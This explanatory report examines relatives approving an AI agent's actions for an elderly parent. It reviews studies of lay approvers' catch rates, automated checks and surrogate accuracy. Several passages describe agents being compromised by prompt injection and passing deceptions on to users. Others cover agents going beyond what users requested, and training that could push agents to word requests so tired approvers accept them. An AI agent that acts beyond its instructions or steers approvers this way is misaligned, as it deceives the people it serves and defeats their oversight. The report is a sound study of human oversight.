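# Family Members as Approvers of an AI Agent's Medical, Financial and Legal Actions

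## What a relative is asked to do when an AI agent needs approval

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as paying, sending, booking or filing. For example, an agent can send a letter to an insurer, whereas a chatbot can draft the letter for a person to send. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to undo, so the companies that sell agents make them stop before certain steps and send a human an approval request, which is a message asking for a yes or no.

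The person who answers an AI agent's request for approval is usually the person who wanted the action taken. When that person can no longer check the agent's work reliably, a daughter, son or spouse answers instead. Each action then involves four parties. The person acted for is the person whose money, health or legal position the action affects. The approver is the relative who must say yes before certain actions go ahead. The agent proposes the action and carries it out. The company that runs the agent sets when it pauses by default and designs the screen on which the approver reads the request. Most approvers are lay, meaning they have no professional training in the field the action belongs to. For example, a retired nurse is a lay approver when the request concerns capital gains tax.

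### How the pause works, and what agents do in late 2026

Approval requests are clearest for purchases, because OpenAI has published the steps for ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent buy things with the user's card. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user first adds a card, which only has to be done once. When the agent has found something to buy, it stops so that the user can review the items, the total and the card, then approve with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token only after the user approves. The token is a stand-in card number that keeps the real one from both the agent and the shop. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed.

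The scan is good evidence of who approved, but not of whether they should have. A list of items with a price gives the approver little basis for judging anything more complicated than a simple purchase. Wallet also treats the buyer and the approver as one person, but in a family arrangement they are different people.

The user's settings partly determine which steps an agent pauses on. OpenAI sells always-on agents called "dots", and according to its *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Families also need to know what happens when nobody answers, because an agent may either wait or proceed while a relative is driving or asleep. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products,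 noted in its entry *ChatGPT Agent* that this earlier OpenAI product could ask the user for feedback but in some cases carry on without it.

These products have gained powers quickly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that it would request permission before consequential actions, and a spokesperson told Sherwood News that OpenAI had trained it to refuse high-risk tasks like banking. In May 2026 ChatGPT users could link their bank accounts, but Quartz (2026) reported that the link was read-only and could not move money. Dots followed in September. Each has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Wallet arrived in November. On December 2 OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, which costs $20 a month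 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*), and American Plus subscribers got Wallet the same day. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) also reported that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a new activity view lets users stop or redirect work in progress.

Even after a relative approves an action, the agent may be unable to complete it because some businesses block agents. Constantin reported that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that the brokerage Schwab and the bank JPMorgan are blocking them too.

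PYMNTS's *AI Is Stepping Up to Care for the Elderly* (2026) describes medication reminders, daily check-ins and help with coordinating care. The likely customers are the nearly 23 million working Americans who look after an older adult. For the first time, they outnumber those looking after young children.

### Ruth and Ana

Ruth, an invented example, is 81 and has early memory loss. She knows what she likes and says so, but she may pay the gas bill twice or forget it. Her agent takes about 40 actions a week: grocery orders, prescription refills, replies to the clinic, bill payments and occasional forms. Her daughter Ana, a teacher who lives two hours away, is the approver. The company that runs the agent lets Ruth name someone else to receive approval requests, so they go to Ana's phone.

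If the agent asked about everything, Ana would get nearly six requests a day, some of them during a lesson. She and Ruth can reduce the number with pre-authorization, permission given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits. OpenAI expects its own users to move toward pre-authorization, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. Some requests will still reach Ana, and answering each one will involve more than pressing a single button.

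### Three questions behind one button

When Ana taps yes, she answers three questions at once: whether Ruth wants this, whether it is medically, financially or legally sound, and whether it is genuine and permitted. The last means that the bill or message behind it is real and that the agent and Ana are both allowed to do this.

In a medical example, Ruth has complained about her knee all week, and the agent asks Ana to approve an order for naproxen, a common over-the-counter painkiller. Ana has heard about the knee too, knows her mother hates being told to put up with pain, and is confident that Ruth wants the tablets. But Ruth also takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and combining it with naproxen raises the risk of serious bleeding. A pharmacist would probably notice the problem within seconds. Ana could miss it however well she knows her mother, because drugstores sell naproxen on open shelves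 and it looks harmless.

In the financial request, the agent proposes to withdraw $18,000 from Ruth's traditional IRA, an American retirement account whose withdrawals count as taxable income, to pay a contractor for a walk-in shower. Ruth clearly wants the shower, and Ana helped choose the tiles. But the whole withdrawal would be taxed in one year and may also make more of Ruth's Social Security benefit taxable, so it might be cheaper to use her savings or split the withdrawal between December and January. That depends on figures Ana has never had a reason to look at. She sees no reason to object to the $18,000 shown in the request, because it is the right price for the shower.

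In the legal request, the agent asks to sign a home-care agency's service agreement so that an aide can start on Monday. Ruth has met the aide and liked her. A clause on the ninth page sends all disputes to private arbitration, so Ruth would give up the right to sue in court if the aide injured her. Ana may well read the clause, but she is less likely to know how much it matters, whether agencies will remove it on request, or whether the law where Ruth lives limits it.

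In all three cases, Ana is the best available judge of what Ruth wants, probably better than the pharmacist, an accountant or a lawyer, but she is a poor judge of whether the action is sound. When she taps to approve, the agent receives the same yes whether she means "my mother would like this" or "I have checked this for drug interactions". Her confidence about what Ruth wants could easily lead her to approve an action without checking that it is sound.

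Whether a request is genuine and permitted is a separate question. Suppose the shower is wanted and the tax treatment is ideal, but a fraudster has sent Ruth a copy of the contractor's invoice with different bank details. If the payment is approved, the money goes to the fraudster. Agents are exposed to this because they read email and web pages, where an outsider can plant text that steers them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's red teams, the testers who attack a product before release, had this worry about ChatGPT agent. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz worried that outsiders could take advantage of personal agents and that the agents could exceed their users' instructions. He would not give current agents access to his email, bank details or health records.

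A company's settings can send Ana the request, but they do not give her the legal authority to decide for Ruth. She may need a power of attorney, a document that gives one person legal authority to act for another.

Ana's lack of training matters less with a suspicious invoice than with the naproxen. She can ring the contractor on a number she already has and ask for the bank details. This takes no expertise, but she has to think of it and have five minutes to do it.

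### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that human oversight of an AI system is mainly meant to reduce risk. It argues that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The argument is conceptual and draws on earlier research rather than an experiment. Its examples come mostly from workplaces, such as factory robots, university admissions, hiring and medical diagnosis, and none involves anyone like Ana. The conditions are still relevant to her, and applying them reveals weak points that a family could easily overlook.

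**Causal power** means that the person can make a real difference to what the system does or to its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a broken stop button or the chance to object in a workplace that routinely ignores the reviewer's objections. Ana's "no" would be a pseudo-option if the agent dropped the naproxen order and then placed it again the next morning after asking Ruth, who has forgotten the refusal. It would also be one if the request reached Ana after the payment had gone out. Ana still has causal power when an option is unattractive. For example, she can refuse the care agreement even though no aide would then come on Monday and she might have to take a day off work and drive for two hours.

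**Epistemic access** means knowing enough, if not everything, about what the system is about to do, what could go wrong, and which step would prevent it. Ana knows Ruth's wishes very well but knows very little about the pharmacology. Sterz and colleagues note that physicians with long experience of a disease will notice a wrong machine diagnosis better than physicians with little, but Ana is not a physician. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that the people who fill this role are typically experts in the field or specialists trained to detect AI failures, whereas family approvers start without either kind of expertise.

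Ana can still meet the definition if she knows a step that would reduce the risk, such as asking the pharmacist before adding any painkiller. This rule is much easier to learn than pharmacology, but it only helps if she recognizes naproxen as a painkiller and has time to call.

**Self-control**, in this framework, means that a person can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Someone badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may someone whose task is so dull that their mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving cars in which almost nothing happens. On their account, a split-second decision can still be a controlled one, so Ana can meet this condition when she approves a request with a quick tap between two lessons. It is more doubtful that she meets it when thirty children are waiting for her attention, or at eleven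 at night after a day of teaching.

**Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to do the job properly, reducing risks while giving due weight to everyone else's interests. Ana loves her mother, but Sterz and colleagues point out that a role conflict can distort good intentions. Their example is a manager who has to pick the best job candidates and also guard against unfair selection. Ana is the approver, but she is also a worried daughter, a worker who would like her evenings back, and perhaps an heir. If she refuses the shower because $18,000 seems a lot of money, she may not be sure herself whether she is protecting Ruth or the estate. Worry can also lead her to refuse ordinary pleasures that her mother wants and can afford.

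Requiring explanations can make this worse. Sterz and colleagues write that people who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report to override the system, they may accept a doubtful output because they cannot justify the override. Ana would face a mild version of this if the app asked her to type a reason each time she refused but not when she approved.

All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Ana is devoted, for example, but that does not help her understand what apixaban does. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A family therefore needs to judge Ana as an approver for each type of request rather than in general, since she could be an effective check on the grocery order and no check at all on the arbitration clause.

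Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this definition, if Ana approved the naproxen but could not have known about the bleeding risk, she was not morally responsible for preventing the harm. Relatives or a court may disagree, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one. When a company sends Ana requests she cannot judge, it gets a record of human approval, but Ruth gets no extra protection.

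### Automation bias, approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

People often use these three terms as if they meant the same thing, which is unfortunate, because the remedies differ.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking because one trusts the machine. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system works well, and that it is then partly rational, because the system is nearly always right. Suppose that one in 200 of the agent's actions would harm Ruth. At 40 actions a week, that is about one every five weeks. Ana could check every action carefully for a month, find nothing wrong, and reasonably decide to spend her evenings on something else. When carelessness has no bad consequences for long enough, it can become a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A more reliable agent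 makes this worse, since it gives her even fewer reasons to check. Ana can show automation bias even when she is fully rested and has only one request to review, because the system has been right all year.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as approval requests accumulate. Because it is caused by volume, Ana might distrust the agent thoroughly and still skim the thirty-eighth request of the week. Faas and colleagues ran workshops that give some idea of how this kind of work feels, though the participants were experts in psychology and computer science, not relatives. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often went through the answers one by one and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. The study gathered experiences and design ideas but did not measure how attention falls over time. Still,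 the participants were checking work in their own subject for less than half an hour, while Ana's requests have no end date. Sending her fewer requests should help with fatigue, but it may do little for automation bias, because the remaining requests come from the same trusted source.

Rubber-stamping is approving without a review that could have led to a refusal. Automation bias or fatigue can cause it, but an alert and suspicious approver may do it too. Suppose Ana spends an hour on Sunday reading all of the home-care agreement, looks up two words, finds no problem she can identify and approves. She would have refused if Ruth had disliked the aide, so her review was real on that point. But she would have approved any legal terms, however bad, if the damage was in language she could not interpret. She therefore rubber-stamped the arbitration clause, and telling her to concentrate harder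 would not have changed that.

If all 40 of a week's requests are sound, Ana should approve all 40, and the record looks the same whether she studied each one or tapped yes while making dinner. The difference shows in how she handles harmful requests. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. It should be read alongside the wrongful refusal rate, the share of sound requests that the approver refuses, because someone who refuses everything catches every harmful action but also prevents Ruth from getting groceries. Researchers have measured how often untrained people notice a bad request, mostly with strangers rather than relatives as approvers.

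## How often lay reviewers notice a harmful action

The largest measurement comes from the AI company Anthropic and concerns computer code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before running commands. In August 2026, the company changed the default on most of its subscription plans to an automated check that reads each command and blocks those that look dangerous, so users now see far fewer approval requests.

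Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's check with human approvers. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

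Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused six of the 116 that the check let through, so putting a tester behind the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. This overlap matters because people often defend human approval by arguing that a person will catch what software misses.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command, and testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest. Fatigue cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

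There are good reasons not to apply 13.6% directly to a family. The testers were reading commands, which are harder to interpret than "pay the gas bill", and they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was testing its own product and reported the result in a post announcing that product as the new default. The post doesn't say how often the testers wrongly refused an action. It is also unclear whether the testers were laypeople. The post calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison calls them "paid developers" (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). If they were developers, the low catch rate came from people working in their own field.

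Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automated check contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users pick their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates are weak evidence about whether people notice harmful requests, since most requests are sound and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections must only reflect a preference for doing the job another way. Still, they show that users of the same product are quite willing to say no when judging whether a plan is what they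 want.

### Everyday errands

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested lay users on tasks much closer to Ruth's. The researchers recruited 347 people from an online research pool and analyzed the 248 who passed their quality checks. Each participant oversaw six simulated errands: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An agent wrote a plan for each errand, and the researchers had picked the errands so that three plans were flawed and three were sound. About half the participants could not edit the plans and only said whether they trusted each one to produce the right result.

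Depending on the errand and the experimental group, 79% to 97% of these participants trusted the flawed plans, and 81% to 97% trusted the sound ones. On average across the published figures, participants distrusted about 13% of the plans in each category, so their distrust did not help identify the flawed ones.

This is slightly unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan did not always fail. The credit card payment was still correct in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. The currency exchange is a clearer case, because the user wanted two transactions, but the plan combined them into one step and the agent carried out only one. This task failed every time the participant could not edit the plan, and at least 80% of those participants had trusted the plan.

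Letting people edit the plans did not help much. It raised the success rate of the currency exchange from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the scores of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Stepping in while the agent was acting produced a clear gain on one errand, the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that broke the instructions. Success there rose from 6% or less to a little over 20%.

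Participants in a newer experiment did far better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans aged 18 to 90 who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterward. One group of 34 had to allow or deny 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

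This group refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a catch rate of about 60% and a wrongful refusal rate of about 6%. The catch rate may be too low, because one of the seven unrequested actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which hardly counts as harmful and which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Without that call, the catch rate is about 68%. Only seven of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that the user was traveling.

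Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, too little for a deep review. They didn't need one, because the bad actions were ones nobody had asked for, and the participants knew what the user had asked for. An unrequested lounge pass looks wrong to anyone who has read the task. They were answering the first of Ana's three questions, whether the person wants this. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to judge whether the plan was sound, and the currency plan looked fine unless the reader understood that the agent could perform only one action per step.

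### When an outsider has compromised the agent

Ana still had to judge whether a request was genuine. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a hard case of this, in which an attacker has already compromised the agent and the agent passes the deception on to its user. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, which included hiring, email, travel and a medical task. Every task contained a deception. Afterward the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted "unsure" as noticing.

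Even by that generous standard, the detection rate was 8.6% among the 183 participants who saw only a basic security notice at the start. The paper's abstract applies this figure to participants in general, but the other 120 had stronger warnings. A reminder that stayed on the screen raised the rate to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Li and colleagues classed 85 of the 303 participants as having perceived an attack. Only 2.7% of participants with the basic notice and 17.2% of those with the interrupting alert could explain what was wrong.

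Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed the deception in it only 7.3% of the time. Knowing that a decision was serious did not make them good at checking it. People who felt sure that they could spot problems with AI did no better than people who did not feel sure.

Professionals in computing noticed harmful actions slightly less often than everyone else, 6.8% against 9.6% with the basic notice. In one of the coding tasks, none of them noticed anything. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of the agent's work but take its process for granted. That name is rather strong for a gap of about three percentage points in small groups, and the experts worked in computing, not in medicine or finance.

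Expertise did help in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people with at least basic skills in Python programming looked for defects in an agent's code. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The two results are compatible if knowing a field helps people find mistakes in the work itself but not tampering with what the agent has read. A retired nurse would then be more likely than Ana to notice the problem with the naproxen, but no more likely to notice that the contractor's bank details were forged.

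### Why reviewers miss things

One explanation is habituation, which means that people stop reading messages they have seen many times. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described paying less attention as permission requests became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought because of a rush to finish something. Yan cites a 2012 study of Android app permissions by Felt and colleagues as evidence that people overlook or misunderstand permission requests. Drawing on research on security warnings, Yan also notes that a warning helps non-experts decide only if it fits the way they already think about the danger.

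Doctors have a similar problem with clinical software that interrupts them with alerts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work by Ancker and colleagues from 2017 on how repeated alerts affect clinicians' willingness to accept them. A tired doctor who overrides an alert and a tired approver who says yes are both choosing the answer that lets the work continue. Ana is worse off than the doctor in one respect, because an alert at least signals that something may be wrong, while an approval request can look exactly the same for a safe painkiller and a dangerous one.

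Warnings can also reassure people. Some of Li and colleagues' participants took the security alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them, and trusted it more afterwards.

The rarity of errors is also part of the explanation, and it matters more as agents improve. He and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and agents have improved greatly since. This is good for Ruth even if it makes Ana less attentive. Suppose that one action in 20 is harmful and Ana catches half of them, so that one action in 40 harms Ruth. If the agent improves until only one action in 200 is harmful, and Ana becomes so complacent that she catches none, actions still harm Ruth only a fifth as often as before. But the family may go on believing that Ana is checking.

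Dissanayake and colleagues found limited evidence that reviewers' attention fades quickly after they see a failure. Their agent produced correct code, code that failed visibly, or code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

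That last figure comes from only six people, and across all tasks participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure, so it is weak evidence. But if a single uneventful task is enough to make a reviewer less attentive, Ana is poorly placed to notice the harmful request, which arrives after about 199 sound ones.

But how easily a layperson could see a fault seems to have mattered more than how often faults occurred. Li and colleagues' participants met a deception in every task, and half of the plans in He and colleagues' study were flawed, yet both groups did much worse than Yan's participants, for whom 39% of actions were bad.

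Anchoring is another problem. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the research, people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own view. An approval request creates this situation because it already contains the decision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied a related narrowing of attention by having 22 people do some web tasks themselves and watch recordings of an agent doing others. The websites contained manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. People reported noticing fewer of these designs while supervising than when they worked alone. One participant admitted never looking at the products that the agent had not clicked.

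Yet supervision often led to better outcomes, avoiding more of the manipulation in 10 of the 16 tasks, the same amount in four and less in two. People tended to stop the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and this protected them from tricks they had not spotted. A relative could likewise refuse anything odd without being able to say what is wrong with it, but would also refuse more actions wrongly. This experiment did not measure wrongful refusals.

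Finally, reviewers lose the context. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to have an agent work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the agent's steps were on the screen. The full record was too long to read comfortably, and in the team's later tests, summaries could hide the mistakes. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had taken a reasonable approach. A better layout may help, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested one such design on 80 volunteers.

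Those 12 people had at least started the task themselves, which Ana usually has not. If Ruth asks the agent for something, Ana first hears of it when the approval request reaches her phone, and she may not know whether the idea came from her mother, the agent or an email the agent read.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people are poor overseers and that overseeing makes them worse at it. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automatic system does, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. To judge an agent's action, a person needs knowledge of the task, awareness of the situation and the habit of thinking critically. People maintain these by doing the task, so once the agent does it, they gradually lose the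 ability to understand the work they approve.

The second part of the argument is about training, where companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can push the agent toward writing requests that way, which tired people then approve even faster. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company rewards approval and approval no longer means that someone has checked.

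Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, often as part of a long plan already under way. They also doubt that there is time to adapt while agents are improving so fast. They partly agree that better explanations will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can raise trust without raising understanding, and that no interface prevents the fatigue of a long session.

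It is a position paper, not an experiment, and much of its recent evidence, some of it self-reported, concerns programmers or people writing with chatbots. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with the paper's argument, but it happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might have reversed it. Showing a lasting loss of skill would require studies that follow the same overseers for months.

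Part of the argument does not fit Ana. She has no pharmacology to forget, and she sees only a few plain-language requests a day, far fewer than the steps a coding agent produces. But she could lose her knowledge of Ruth's affairs. A daughter who pays her mother's bills herself knows roughly what the gas costs, which contractor is doing the shower and what the pharmacist said last month. After two years of tapping yes, she may know none of this, and without that knowledge a forged invoice may not look strange to her. This extends Mitchell and colleagues' reasoning to a case they do not discuss, but it seems the most plausible way for a relative to get worse at reviewing requests.

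### How much of this applies to a relative

None of these experiments used relatives as approvers. Participants reviewed actions for their own tasks or for tasks the researchers had given them, and most had no personal stake in the consequences. Two reasons to expect Ana to do better are that she sees fewer requests and that she cares what happens to Ruth.

Seeing fewer requests should protect her from the worst of the fatigue, but it probably doesn't do much more, since even the early catch rate in Anthropic's study was only 17%. Yan's experiment tested this more directly. An AI model screened the 18 actions for a second group of 44 people and passed on only ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Although a much larger share of what they saw was bad, the shorter list did not improve their judgment. They refused 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the 60% refused by people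 who saw all 18. Both groups finished within a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about fatigue over months.

The effect of caring is harder to assess because nobody has measured it. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they check more carefully when the stakes are high. Li and colleagues' medical result suggests the opposite, although the stakes in that study weren't real. Caring probably leads reviewers to spend more time. Participants did spend longer on the hidden defects they resolved (10.8 minutes on average) than on the ones they missed (5.8 minutes), but more time helps only reviewers who know where to look.

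The daughter's age may make her slightly less likely to notice a harmful action. In Li and colleagues' study, participants aged 35 and over noticed 5.5% of the deceptions, compared with 9.4% for younger participants, and the child of an 81-year-old is probably 35 or older.

Ana's main advantage is that she knows Ruth. Anthropic's automated check is weaker at judging whether a user agreed to an action. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A daughter who knows that her mother would never have asked for an action can help catch this kind of error. Anthropic itself does not regard the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

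Ruth's agent takes about 2,080 actions a year. If one in 200 is harmful, that is about ten harmful actions. If Ana saw every action and performed like the first group in Yan's study, she would stop about six of the ten. She would also refuse about 120 sound actions, or 20 for every harmful one she stopped, and Ruth would notice when groceries didn't arrive. If Ana performed like Anthropic's testers, she would stop one or two of the ten.

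Neither rate is likely to hold for every kind of harmful action. Ana might do better than Yan's strangers when the agent does something Ruth would not want. When Ruth does want it and the problem is a drug interaction or a tax rule, He and colleagues' results suggest that Ana could doubt good and bad requests about equally often. Her accuracy would depend more on how many of the ten are of this second kind than on how conscientious she is.

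## Which medical actions a relative can judge

Ana's advantage over a stranger, if she has one, is that she knows what Ruth wants. Medical researchers have tested this kind of knowledge for decades, because hospitals often need a surrogate, a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. The surrogate is usually a relative, and most American states tell surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen.

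### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, then separately asking the surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have assigned, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

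Raw agreement can overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013), 200 emergency-department patients who were not having a stroke said what they would want if they had one. The relative or friend with each patient answered the same questions separately. Across four scenarios, the pairs agreed 76.5% of the time.

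The first scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Of the 200 patients, 195 wanted the drug, and 195 surrogates said yes to it. The pairs agreed 96% of the time, but complete strangers answering at those rates would agree about 95.1% of the time (0.975 × 0.975 for two yeses, plus 0.025 × 0.025 for two noes). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the pairs achieved:

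kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first scenario had the highest kappa of the four, and a question about joining a clinical trial had the lowest, at −0.02.

Five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates predicted one of those refusals. A stranger who approved the drug for everyone would have been right about 195 patients, three more than the surrogates. In the second scenario, 19 patients preferred a procedure to remove the clot, and the surrogates identified two of them.

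Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading here because it comes out low whenever nearly everyone gives the same answer. They also report a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.96 for the first scenario. Their objection to kappa seems fair if the question is how often patients would get the treatment they want, but kappa is more relevant to approving an agent's actions. An agent can already assume that Ruth wants what most people want, so Ana's knowledge matters most when Ruth wants something unusual. Five refusals are too few to show whether relatives can recognize unusual wishes.

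The surrogates' confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. They rated their certainty 8.4 out of 10 in the first scenario and 7.5 in the fourth, where they agreed with the patient only 49% of the time.

### Whether talking about it helps

Some studies have found that discussing a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, including a 1998 study by Sulmasy and colleagues of 300 pairs of patients and their surrogates. The odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail about end-of-life care, but less than half as high when the surrogate had experience with life-sustaining treatment.

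A 2008 study of 2,750 pairs by Moorman, also in the review, found that discussion made surrogates less uncertain but no less likely to be wrong. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, cite two randomized trials in which prior conversations did not improve accuracy. The trials deserve more weight than Sulmasy's result because families who talk in detail may already have understood each other better.

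What a relative and a patient discuss may also affect how well the relative predicts the patient's wishes. In a study of 14 pairs that Clayton and colleagues include, all the surrogates who watched a video of a person with advanced dementia predicted correctly, against 33% of those who only heard a description. The sample is too small to give more than a hint, but some errors may arise because the relative and the patient picture the illness differently.

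Families may also see no need for the conversation. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analyzed answers from 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over about their partners' wishes. More than 80% felt they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but only between 35% and 81% answered correctly, depending on the question. People who felt well informed were somewhat more accurate.

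On average, these partners matched 5.1 of 11 end-of-life preferences exactly, but they got 8.6 right when they only had to say whether something was important or unimportant. As in the stroke study, some of that improvement comes from answers that are easy to guess, because almost everyone wants to be free of pain. But another study in the review by Clayton and colleagues found a similar pattern among 267 pairs in which the patient had cognitive impairment. Relatives generally knew which values mattered to the patient, but on 16 of 24 items they underestimated how much. Ana may therefore know that Ruth dislikes hospitals without knowing that Ruth would put up with a lot of pain to stay out of one.

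### Mistaking one's own wishes for the patient's

Relatives seem to fill gaps in their knowledge with their own preferences. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, asked 90 family pairs at a Saudi hospital to rank 47 statements about the end of life, first for themselves and then as they thought the other person would. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predictor's own ranking (0.68) than with the other person's (0.42). Controlling for the predictor's own views reduced the correlation with the other person's ranking to 0.26.

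Parents and children did worst at predicting which treatment results the other would find acceptable, with 35% agreement, compared with 55% for spouses and 67% for siblings. The study had only 30 pairs of each kind, and the participants' average age was 35, so Ana should not conclude that an aunt would be a better approver. But she should be suspicious when the wishes she attributes to Ruth match her own.

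Relatives may also accept more treatment for someone they love than they would for themselves. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) asked 12 older British couples to imagine life-threatening illnesses and varied the chance that a burdensome treatment would work. On average, people accepted the treatment for their partner at a chance of recovery about nine percentage points lower than they required for themselves. In interviews, they overwhelmingly said they had tried to follow their partner's wishes.

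### Life support is not a prescription refill

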